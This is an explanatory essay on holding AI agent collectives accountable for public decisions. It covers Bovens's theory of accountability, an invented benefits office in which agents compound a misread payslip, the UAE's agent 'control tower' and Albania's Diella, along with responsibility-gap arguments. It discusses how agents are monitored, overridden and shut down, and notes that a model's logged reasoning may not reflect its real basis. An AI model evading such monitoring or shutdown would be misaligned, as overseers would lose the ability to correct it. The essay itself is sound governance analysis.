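# Accountability for AI systems that run public decisions: oversight, contestation and shutdown

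## What is a governing AI collective, and what would it mean to hold one accountable?

A governing AI collective is a set of AI agents that jointly prepare, make and carry out public decisions, meaning decisions under state authority that affect people's rights, duties, money or services. Examples include settling a benefit claim, auditing a tax return and awarding a contract. Some governments give AI agents parts of this work, but no known state runs on such a collective. The relevant literature is mostly definitions, formal argument and political theory older than the technology.

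The older theory of accountability concerns who must explain themselves to whom, and what happens if the explanation is bad. Political scientists developed it for ministers, officials and agencies. It is harder to apply to an AI collective because no single official or agent makes the whole decision.

### From one scoring tool to many agents

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, helps screen child-welfare cases with a machine-learning system that combines administrative records into a risk score. An auditor with a question about a case would naturally start with the score and the official who saw it. Santoro, however, in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), counts the tool among systems that already amount to delegated authority, because they shape choices as well as inform them. It is still a single tool, used by one office, with one kind of output.

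An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and uses software tools to act, for instance to query a tax database, write to a case file or order a payment, rather than only returning a score. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties that agents have to varying degrees: autonomy, efficacy (how far the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction at each step, matters most for public decisions because it helps determine where human checks are needed.

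The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes a single agent from "agentic AI", meaning several coordinated agents that split up a task, delegate parts of it and work for long periods with little supervision. The distinction comes from the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, a summary of its *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). A governing AI collective is narrower than agentic AI in this sense because it covers only public decisions, but it is also broader because nothing has to coordinate the agents. Two departments' agents that write to the same database and react to each other's entries would qualify. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, by de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), researchers at a bank's AI laboratory, draws a similar boundary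 for finance. Its definition includes components that never exchange a message but produce a joint outcome because they share data, tools or feedback.

The evidence is also weaker for collectives than for single tools. A person can review each of a chatbot's outputs, but agents act across several systems without anyone reviewing each step. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that findings about chatbots therefore do not transfer to agents. None of the papers it reviewed studied agents.

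The benefits office described here is invented because no real example exists at full scale. It makes 40,000 decisions a day. An intake agent turns forms and documents into data, an eligibility agent applies the rules, a fraud agent compares each claim with other records, a payment agent sends or holds the money, and an appeals agent sorts complaints into queues. A sixth agent monitors the other five and alerts a small human team. Caseworkers can open any file, though no rule requires them to.

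### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, deliberately defined accountability narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union. His definition involves an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum that the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must be obliged to come forward, so an agency that publishes what it likes, when it likes, does not meet this condition. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and, especially after a failure, explain and justify it. The forum can ask whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It then passes judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

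Bovens sided with the scholars who require the possibility of a sanction, against those who thought reporting and debate were enough. The sanction need not be imposed, but without the possibility of one the actor is only supplying information. He preferred the looser word "consequences" to "sanctions", since ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people redress. A consequence can be a fine, a resignation, bad publicity or a veto with which the forum blocks or amends the actor's decision. It can also come through another body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

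This narrow definition is useful because it separates accountability from transparency, participation and control. If the invented office publishes a live dashboard of approvals, refusals and waiting times, it is being transparent. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise the numbers. Consulting claimants' groups about next year's rules is participation, which feeds into a policy beforehand, whereas accountability looks back at what the actor did. An engineer who rewrites the eligibility agent's instructions exercises control, but the office still hasn't explained its conduct to anyone.

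Bovens allows the accountable actor to be an organisation, so the benefits agency can be one, with a minister answering for it in parliament. The software agents themselves fit the role badly. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) ask what it would take for such agents to give accounts, demand accounts from one another and change their behaviour as a result. They reason that a rational agent would devote more resources to goals for which it could face a sanction. An agent might do so if someone designed it that way, but a claimant who has missed a month's rent gains nothing from a penalty inside the software. Cranefield and Oren also list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, compensating the person, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Compensation needs someone with a budget, and a guarantee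 needs someone who can change a procedure, a contract or a law. For now, therefore, holding the collective to account means holding the agency and the people behind it to account for what the agents jointly do. Dividing the blame among those people is also difficult, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

Bovens gives three purposes for accountability, each with its own test of whether an arrangement works. The first is democratic control. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that gave it power. The test is whether elected bodies can monitor what the executive does and get it to change. The second is preventing concentrations of power, an idea he traces to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists. The test is whether courts, auditors and other counterweights have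 enough investigative power to uncover abuse and strong enough sanctions to deter it. The third is learning. Officials who regularly face evidence of their failures have a reason to improve, and others in similar posts can see what works.

These tests can give conflicting results. When a court strikes down a rule, it may serve the constitutional purpose at the expense of the democratic one, because it limits what an elected legislature can do. The invented office could do very well on learning, using feedback from appeals to make fewer errors every month, while parliament has no practical way to change what counts as a sign of fraud. Preventing concentrations of power matters no less for agents with state authority than for human society, because whoever sets the fraud threshold in that office sets it for 40,000 decisions a day, without needing the cooperation of hundreds of officials. Cranefield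 and Oren suspect that it matters less for systems of software agents, which may be true of agents that answer mainly to one another.

### Oversight, contestation, override and shutdown

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it, including by halting a process or overriding a single output. This definition is sensible for designing a control room, but for public decisions it can hide who holds which power. The analyst who watches the statistics, the caseworker who can change one award, the claimant who objects and the minister who can switch everything off are usually different people, so it is clearer to treat their four powers separately.

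| Power | Who holds it | Over what | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervisors in the office; auditors and regulators outside it | How the system works across many cases | Continuously or at intervals |
| Contestation | The affected person, who starts it; a reviewer or court with power to change the outcome, who must answer | A decision, or the rule behind it | Usually after the person learns of the decision |
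| Override | A caseworker, appeal body or court with authority over the case | A particular decision, while the system keeps running | Before the decision takes effect, or later if someone can still undo it |
| Shutdown | Whoever has legal authority and technical access, such as the agency's head | An agent, a function or the whole system | In an emergency, or after a finding of serious fault |

Contestation differs from oversight and shutdown because the person exercising it cannot complete it alone. A claimant's objection is only a complaint unless someone with authority has to reply. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), which analysed written submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that someone must first settle what people can contest, who may do so, who answers for the decision and what kind of review follows. One submission proposed extending the right to people whom an algorithm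 might affect in future, so that they could challenge a rule before it harms anyone. *Designing for Contestation* (2019) looks to administrative law for a model, arguing that states built it to let individuals hold government to its decisions.

Override differs from the rest in its timing. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when an agent's action is irreversible, such as a financial transaction, and this leaves an unacceptable risk to people's health, safety or rights, reviewing it afterwards is not enough. Someone must be able to step in before it happens. The paper also proposes a way to do this without stopping everything. The software traces which planned actions depend on the one under review, holds those, and carries on with the others. An official could hold one payment while thousands of unrelated ones go out.

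Authority alone does not give a person any of these powers in practice. Gaube and colleagues argue that to intervene, a person must also understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough causal influence to change it. Giving an official responsibility without that influence creates what they call an illusion of control.

### One claim through the office

A warehouse worker loses shifts and claims housing support. He uploads three payslips, one of which covers two pay periods, and the intake agent records that one as a single month's income. His file now overstates his income. A caseworker could spot the mistake in a minute if the system kept the payslip next to the extracted figure, but nobody opens the file.

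The eligibility agent applies the income rule correctly to the wrong number and reduces his award. An auditor who tested this agent alone would find no fault in it. The fraud agent then finds that the recorded income is higher than the figure the man gave on his form, and marks the claim as medium risk. The payment agent holds every medium-risk claim for verification. The caseworker can still prevent the harm with an override at this point, but just pressing "release" would only send him the reduced sum. The caseworker has to correct the income and then rerun the eligibility and fraud checks.

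The man gets a letter saying his claim is awaiting verification. The letter doesn't mention the income figure, so he can object to the delay but can't tell that a payslip caused it. When he appeals, the appeals agent finds no final decision on the file, classes his appeal as premature and puts it in the slow queue. He has used his right to contest the decision, but his rent falls due before anyone reads his appeal.

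Meanwhile, the monitoring agent checks the error rate of each of the other five agents against its normal range. All are within range, so the human team gets no alert. A supervisor would see that people with double payslips wait for weeks only if she linked the intake records to the payment holds. She could then ask to shut down the fraud agent, or only the automatic holds. Stopping the payment agent would be simpler, but it would also leave every other claimant without money unless the office had enough fallback capacity, which is the number of decisions that people or a simpler system could handle instead.

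Nobody in this story refused the claim.

### Harder than an ordinary agency

Ordinary agencies also lose payslips, divide their work among departments and hire contractors. The invented office is harder to hold to account mostly because of differences in degree, starting with its speed and volume. It makes 40,000 decisions a day, so if one in a hundred is wrong, 400 people a day are affected. If a caseworker needed ten minutes to check a file, checking every decision would take more than 800 people working eight-hour days.

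Existing oversight is much slower than this. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies. The agencies' data-protection and security units have real power, including vetoes over projects, but they get involved only when there is a new project, a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment. After approval, the officials did not generally treat governance as a continuing process. Agents generate events all the time and across departmental lines, and Schmitz and colleagues conclude that separate compliance units could not keep up. Interviews with six people, all recruited through one training course, are decent evidence of how some offices arrange approval today, but a thin basis for a general claim about public administration. The claim that agents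 would overwhelm those offices is a plausible inference.

Interaction between components also makes responsibility hard to assign, as it did in the warehouse worker's case. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues offer a small proof that checking each component is not enough. In it, two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has thin files, meaning little recorded history. Each component estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, which is larger for thin files. With made-up numbers, two applicants might both deserve a 60, but the penalty lowers one to 55 and the thin-file applicant to 45, below the cut-off of 50. The local check tests only whether applicants with the same final score get the same decision, so every component always passes even though the thin-file group gets fewer loans.

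The proof is sound, but it shows slightly less than the argument about collectives needs. It would also work with a single component, because the harm comes from a shared way of measuring people and a check that looks at the wrong thing. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe their related credit simulation as mainly an example of shared signals and measurement quality, and they claim no evidence from real deployments. Their list of other ways local checks can fail is closer to the benefits office case. It includes chains of individually valid permissions that add up to an action nobody authorised, and joint outcomes that no component's owner can explain. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) makes a more ambitious formal claim about such outcomes, on the premise that agents working together can behave quite differently from how any one of them was designed.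 Santoro traces the problem to the objectives and trade-offs that designers fix before the first case arrives, which leaves a reviewer at the end of the chain seeing the effects but not the causes. He illustrates this with a hypothetical city, so it too is an argument rather than an empirical finding.

Suppliers add a further difficulty. The invented office might rent the model behind its intake agent from one company, buy its fraud agent from a second and run both on the servers of a third. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 developers of large models and traced links of this kind through more than 13,000 public documents, finding about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals and is most complete around those developers. They argue that dependence gives suppliers power and that responsibility fragments when many organisations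 build a system together, but these are their reasons for making the map, not findings from it.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains how the fragmentation arises. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may also not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from how several suppliers' products work together and appear only once the customer uses them. If the company behind the intake model changes how it reads payslips, the office may notice only that more claims are on hold. A manager can call in a clerk and ask what changed, but her agency's contract determines whether she can ask the company and get an answer she can check.

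## How much public decision-making do AI agents carry out today?

Public evidence suggests that AI agents prepare some public decisions but make few, if any, on their own. This evidence is thin and comes mostly from governments describing their own programmes. A minister can announce that agents will run a service, then launch an agent that looks up information for the clerk who still runs it. Governments publicise these announcements far more than the details of what an agent is allowed to do, which are the only way to tell who decides a case.

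### The United Arab Emirates' plan for half of government

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and ruler of Dubai, announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a policy of collecting data once and sharing it across departments. If both plans succeed, agents in different ministries will work from the same records. That would come close to a governing AI collective, even if no single program coordinates the agents.

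The 50% figure is hard to interpret because it counts services and operations, and one service might involve a hundred decisions a year or a million. A ministry might also count a service as transformed when an agent only fills in the forms. In May the Cabinet left much of the measuring to the ministries. According to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, each minister or agency head leads a team that carries out the change, sets targets and chooses the indicators for evaluating it.

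The prime minister had already said that he would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology. This makes ministers accountable to him for slow adoption, but neither official text mentions a similar consequence for a minister whose agents get cases wrong. The Cabinet ordered the drafting of a federal law that would cover liability and patients' rights, but only for health services.

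The first four agents arrived on 20 May, with more modest jobs than the language used in April had suggested. According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services for the state, and the "customer happiness" agent finds information for the employees who answer the public. The technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults, so it may well act by itself, but its actions affect computers rather than anyone's rights.

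The tax auditing agent comes closest to making a public decision. It helps verify and review data, which the government expects to speed up audits and improve compliance. The National's description does not make clear whether the agent can start an audit or only pass its findings to an auditor. None of the four agents is described as setting a tax bill, awarding a contract or refusing a claim. An agent that only prepares the file can still cause harm, as with the misread payslip in the invented benefits office, but a person who objects can at least name the official who made the decision.

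In August a UAE national committee issued a design guide for government services that use AI agents. Under the guide, a person would say what they want, and an assistant would work out the steps, carry them out and deal with the various authorities. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), the assistant must explain the steps and get the person's approval before acting, and the person must be able to object or make corrections. If something unusual happens, an employee takes over with the full record, so the person doesn't have to explain the request again.

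These rules make sense for renewing a document, where the citizen starts the process and both sides want it finished. They are poorly suited to a tax audit, which the state starts without asking the taxpayer's permission. An official who presented the guide said the government judges an assistant by whether it completes the service and gets the person the result they want. But in a disputed claim, the right result may be a refusal. The newspaper's account also does not identify who must answer an objection or include a deadline for a reply.

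### The control tower and its readers

Gulf News reported in *Every federal AI agent will be monitored* that the UAE government has built a "control tower" to which every federal AI agent must connect. Omar Al Olama, the country's minister of state for AI, described the monitoring at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai on 14 October. The tower logs each action an agent takes and, in his words, every "specific thought". People and AI systems continuously audit the agents to make sure they stay within their authority.

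If it works as he described, a common log would make it much easier to trace an error, such as the misread payslip in the invented benefits office, from one agent to the next. The logged "thoughts", presumably text that a model generates while it works through a task, are weaker evidence than the logged actions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* warns that a model's explanation may sound authoritative without reflecting the actual basis of its decision. It is therefore easier for an auditor to check whether a payment went out than to check why.

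Al Olama explained the choice of 50% by saying that officials had mapped all government services and concluded that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. The government was not considering the remaining 30% because it judged the risk of a mistake too high. Gulf News doesn't list the services or explain the method behind these figures, so they are the government's own estimate. The figures also don't measure autonomy. Al Olama said that some document renewals left more room for autonomous decisions, while riskier services needed stricter oversight, and it seems both could fall within the 70%.

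He set one firm limit, calling any decision by an agent that would affect a person's livelihood a "red line". Read broadly, this is hard to reconcile with the agents already launched, since a tax audit or the loss of a government contract can ruin a small business. The tax and procurement agents may comply if they only assist officials. The limit then depends on how well officials check the agents' work, because if they approve whatever an agent prepares, the agent is in effect making the decision.

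The April and May texts do not mention who outside the executive can read the logs, and neither do the reports of the October panel by Gulf News and WAM (2026), the state news agency. They mention no access for a court, a legislature, an independent auditor or the person whose case an agent handled. Such access may exist under rules that these sources leave out. Without it, the tower could help officials learn from their agents' mistakes, but it would do little for Bovens's other two purposes, democratic control and preventing concentrations of power. The taskforce driving the programme is not an outside check either, because the minister of cabinet affairs chairs it. Neither news report mentions whether the tower's operators can stop an agent or reverse what it has done.

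There is some doubt about what the UAE government said on responsibility. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that when something harms a citizen, the institution that deployed the agent is responsible, not the agent. WAM attributes almost the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital minister, who sat on the same panel. The principle is reasonable whoever said it, but a harmed citizen could not safely cite the remark as UAE policy.

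### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a virtual minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella was already an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it answered questions about public services.

Albania's president, Bajram Begaj, named 16 ministers on 15 September, and Diella was not among them, as Euronews Albania reported in *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. Article 2 of his 12 September decree appointing Rama instead made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister. When journalists asked Begaj whether this broke the constitution, he stopped short of calling the role a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated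 minister to tackle corruption* (2025).

A month later, the German broadcaster DW looked for evidence that Diella made decisions and found none (*Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). On the portal it was still a smiling avatar that gave simple answers. DW also reported that the government had published nothing about Diella's training data, its code or the people supervising it. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot working within defined limits. That month Diella won a government innovation award at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions.

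Some commentary describes Diella's planned role as if it were already in effect. Verfassungsblog's *Accession by Algorithm* (2026) describes Diella as an agent whose work includes deciding who receives public tenders, but gives no example of a tender that Diella has decided. The article is more useful on supervision, reporting that the prime minister's office and executive agencies oversee the system and that no parliamentary committee is responsible for it.

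Diella may never handle public procurement, the job that made it famous. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) reports an understanding that the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs Albania's digital government, will buy a different AI system for procurement. The paper, written for a civil-society organisation, draws on one interview with a procurement expert and a questionnaire to the procurement agency. AKSHI did not answer Brojka's questions, so the planned purchase remains unconfirmed.

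Brojka's reading of the law is more reliable. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to let AI help draft requests for proposals, support digital auctions and monitor contracts. AI may also automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint. That last use looks most like a public decision, since freezing a tender delays every company that has bid. The amendments do not specify how officials should monitor such a system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

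In December 2025 a special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, while prosecutors investigated alleged corruption and abuse of office. Shehu reports that the case concerns suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. These are allegations, but they bear on Rama's case for an AI minister, which was that software cannot take a bribe. That is less of a safeguard if the people who buy and maintain the software can be bribed.

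### Albania's court cases

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company that helped produce it. She says she agreed in December 2024 to let the portal's assistant use her likeness for one year and never agreed to play a minister. She wants €1 million. The government says her claim has no basis. By March 2026 the administrative court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the case go ahead, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). The dispute is about personal data. If Bisha won, Diella could lose her likeness, but the ruling would not clarify how a company that had lost a tender could challenge the decision.

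Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers challenged the decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. The Constitutional Court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News reported in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

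The Court published its reasons on 9 November. It could not review the disputed clauses as it would review legislation, because they concerned only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. The lawmakers also could not bring a dispute over powers between institutions, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The question of Diella's eligibility for office did not arise, because nobody had appointed it to one. Radio Nacional, in *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), reports that the Court called Diella a platform for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality or capacity to act independently. This describes Diella's purpose, but the report cites no tender in which it has processed anything.

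The Court went beyond the case and set out principles for AI in public administration. Using AI cannot create, extend or transfer a public power, and responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave that power. Institutions need a clear legal basis for using AI and must keep it under human oversight. They must also be able to suspend a system when there is a risk that someone will manipulate or compromise its data. Radio Nacional does not report whether they must also be able to suspend a system that makes wrong decisions from sound data.

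Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the Court should have decided the substance of the complaint, because a minister has to be a natural person who can bear political and legal responsibility, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). Their objection has some force, because the majority said clearly who is responsible in principle but turned away the complainants and did not test any actual use of Diella against its own principles. The procurement law still lacks a liability rule.

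### Estonia and the United States

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* presents Estonia's state chatbot, Bürokratt, as an early glimpse of agentic government. At first, Bürokratt gave answers that programmers had written by hand. Developers are now adding a language model that can search state databases by itself when someone asks a complicated question. In the long run, Bürokratt would be a single point of contact that directs the AI agents of different agencies. On this description, it can find information and answer questions but has no authority to grant or refuse anything.

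The United States opened America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entry point for federal information. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November that people would later be able to sign in and have the site do tasks for them. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reports that staff at the federal health department and its Medicare and Medicaid agency can use AI models to compare and analyse documents but do not have agents.

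Gleason did describe an agent involved in a public decision, but it was working for her. She had spent months trying to recover taxes that the District of Columbia had withheld by mistake. The agent discovered that the city was waiting for a utility bill to prove where she lived, uploaded one and followed up by phone. She could not yet confirm that the refund would arrive. An applicant's agent can make repeated requests, but the city still makes the decision.

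### What researchers have studied

Much of the older software has more direct authority over people's claims than any of these agents appears to have. The typology makes this easier to see because it sorts government systems by what officials and citizens can do with them, such as inspect their logic or contest a result. It puts two systems in different categories only when their technical difference matters for a public value like accountability or non-discrimination.

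| Type | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-coded | Programmers write the decision rules | Benefit-eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | The system learns its rules from data, and experts can still inspect them | Allegheny County's screening tool, which scores families from 1 to 20 |
| Black-box | The system learns rules that even experts cannot properly inspect | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants |
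| General-purpose | An agency adapts a model that a supplier trained for many uses | New York City's MyCity chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | A model uses tools and acts over several steps towards a goal | Bürokratt, as Estonia plans it |

The American benefit platforms apply eligibility rules to real claims, and caseworkers often review only a sample of the results before they become final. When these platforms failed, the usual cause was a wrongly coded rule. A system can also do harm without the authority to decide cases. MyCity, for example, gave employers incorrect advice that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

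None of the 91 papers reviewed for the typology studied agents. Its researchers took the most-cited papers of each year from 2019 to 2025, separately for journals of public administration and of digital government, and then screened them. Other research has addressed agents, including Schmitz and colleagues' interviews with German officials about how agencies might oversee them. Choosing papers by citations also favours established topics, and agentic systems began to emerge only in 2023. The sample ends in 2025, months before the UAE launched its first four agents, so it could not have included a study of them.

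## Who is responsible when no single person or agent made the decision?

Governments already assign responsibility for decisions that no single official made. A minister answers for her department's mistakes even if she never saw the file, and an employer usually pays for harm that an employee causes at work. The same approach can cover AI agents, and it is probably enough to get a claimant compensated. It is less useful for finding out who did something wrong, which an agency needs to know to avoid repeating the mistake. The literature on this question is almost entirely philosophy, legal theory and formal argument.

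### Many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Many officials contribute to a government decision in many different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or to blame the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly.

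In his later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) criticises the usual answers. A leader who "takes responsibility" for a disaster typically suffers few consequences, and the announcement often ends the search for anyone else who was responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. It doesn't spare them either, since they bear many of the consequences of a penalty and have to carry out the reforms. Thompson accepts fining an organisation if someone also examines what its members did.

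Whether we can find someone responsible depends largely on how we describe the failure. Perhaps no one person caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but someone may well have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, in the invented benefits office, nobody caused the whole chain of events from the warehouse worker's misread payslip to his unread appeal. But somebody accepted the intake agent without testing it on payslips that cover two pay periods, and somebody decided that the payment agent should hold every medium-risk claim.

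Ignorance also excuses officials less than it might seem to. Thompson argues that an executive need not have foreseen a particular subordinate's mistake, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them. Misreading documents is surely one of these patterns. According to *Restoring Responsibility*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his book of that name, he judges junior staff by what an average official could have achieved in the circumstances. A caseworker who had no reason to open the man's file would bear little blame by this standard, and the manager who gave her no reason to open it would bear more.

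Thompson accepts that the harm from a financial crisis or a terrorist attack can still exceed what all the individuals involved can fairly answer for, even added together. He proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design from then on. An independent investigation first separates individual mistakes from structural defects. The government then appoints overseers to monitor the structure and either change it or recommend changes. If the organisation fails again in the same way, everyone knows whose job it was to prevent that. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

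Thompson's example of how not to investigate is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. It wrote of a "failure of imagination" and reported that agencies had not shared information, without identifying who should have shared it. Thompson objects that reformers could not tell from the report which jobs to redesign. In the benefits office, the missing job is fairly easy to identify, because nobody was assigned to compare intake records with payment holds.

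### The responsibility gap

Thompson was writing about officials who could have known better. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns, there may be no such person. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. But a learning machine changes its behaviour in ways that neither can predict, even in principle, so Matthias thinks it would be unfair to hold them responsible. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

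It is doubtful that nobody is responsible for an act just because nobody could predict it. The benefits agency can't predict which claims its agents will get wrong, but it can measure how often they make mistakes, and its managers decide whether to run the system at that error rate. The argument is more convincing for a kind of failure nobody has seen before, such as one that appears only when two suppliers' products are used together. Even then, it is reasonable to ask what tests the agency ran and how quickly it reacted.

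It also helps to specify which kind of responsibility is missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A gap in one does not necessarily mean a gap in the others. For example, an agency can fully explain a failure to parliament and pay compensation even when no individual did anything that deserves punishment.

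Many critics of Matthias argue that existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Haileleol Tibebu and Hewan Shemtaga argue that this is true only up to a point. They offer a proof that, once AI agents become autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individuals can meet four basic requirements.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

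Tibebu and Shemtaga model people and AI agents as points in a network, with an arrow wherever one member's output affects another's behaviour. They then try to divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, one for each member. Legitimate shares have to satisfy four axioms:

- Attributability: a member can bear responsibility only for an outcome that it helped to cause.
- Foreseeability bound: a member's share cannot be larger than the probability of the outcome, given the member's own action and what it knew at the time.
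- Non-vacuity: at least one member's share must reach some minimum, so that responsibility doesn't dissolve into crumbs.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The trouble arises when the network contains a loop with at least one person and one AI agent. The benefits office could easily have one. The fraud agent flags a claim, the payment agent holds it, a caseworker decides whether to release it, and the fraud agent adjusts what it flags based on her decision. The number of claims on hold then depends on how all three respond to one another.

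The result depends on two measures of an agent's autonomy. Executive autonomy is how often the agent acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, from 0, where the supervisor's beliefs fully determine them, to 1, where there is no connection. The product of the two is roughly the share of the agent's behaviour that is its own and that others can't predict. If the loop contains several AI agents, the result depends on the lowest product among them.

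The central lemma is that no member of the loop, human or artificial, can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability higher than 1 minus this product. Suppose that both AI agents in the benefits loop score 0.9 for executive autonomy and 0.9 for epistemic autonomy. The product is 0.81, so each member can foresee the outcome with a probability of at most 0.19. By the foreseeability bound, each can then bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility, and the three members together can bear at most 0.57. Completeness requires the shares to sum to 1, and attributability rules out assigning the rest to anyone outside the loop, so at least 0.43 remains unassigned.

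A loop of n members can bear a total responsibility of at most n × (1 − autonomy). This total reaches 1 only if autonomy is no higher than 1 − 1/n, the threshold that Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. For three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If a network has several such loops, the smallest one sets the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity, because the other three axioms are enough to produce it.

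Three made-up systems illustrate the theorem. In a hospital, a diagnostic model, a treatment recommender and a physician form a loop with an autonomy of 0.175, low enough that responsibility can still be complete. A trading firm, at 0.621, is much closer to the point where it can't be, and if its agents' autonomy rises to 0.70, a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. In the third system, a government uses four AI systems to draft policy, summarise public comments, analyse the impact of regulations and handle letters for 20 elected officials and staff. The theorem doesn't apply to this government at any level of autonomy, because the officials review everything and the AI systems don't respond to them during the same decision. The model doesn't account for whether the officials can review all this material properly.

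Tibebu and Shemtaga's most important claim for public agencies is that audits and oversight boards cannot help once an agent's autonomy passes the threshold. They reason that these measures change who gets the blame but not what anyone could have foreseen. Transparency helps only by making an agent's beliefs less independent, which they count as a reduction in autonomy. If they are right, a government that lets its agents become too autonomous cannot compensate by adding inspectors.

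### Does the proof work?

The foreseeability bound is the hardest axiom to accept. A driver who races past a school might have one chance in a hundred of hitting a child. If he does hit one, few people would hold him only 1% responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound with the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. But the driver could have slowed down. His responsibility depends on whether he had a safer alternative, not on whether he could have predicted the crash.

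The bound also excludes some of the usual legal answers. Under strict liability, a person or company pays for certain harms even when it was not at fault and, often, did not foresee them. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider giving one human overseer the minimum share, even if she had no effect on the outcome, and dividing the rest among the others. They treat this as giving up the axioms on causation and foresight, which is correct within their model. But governments have long gone further by making ministers answer for mistakes they neither made nor foresaw, so the theorem hardly shows that existing institutions have no options left.

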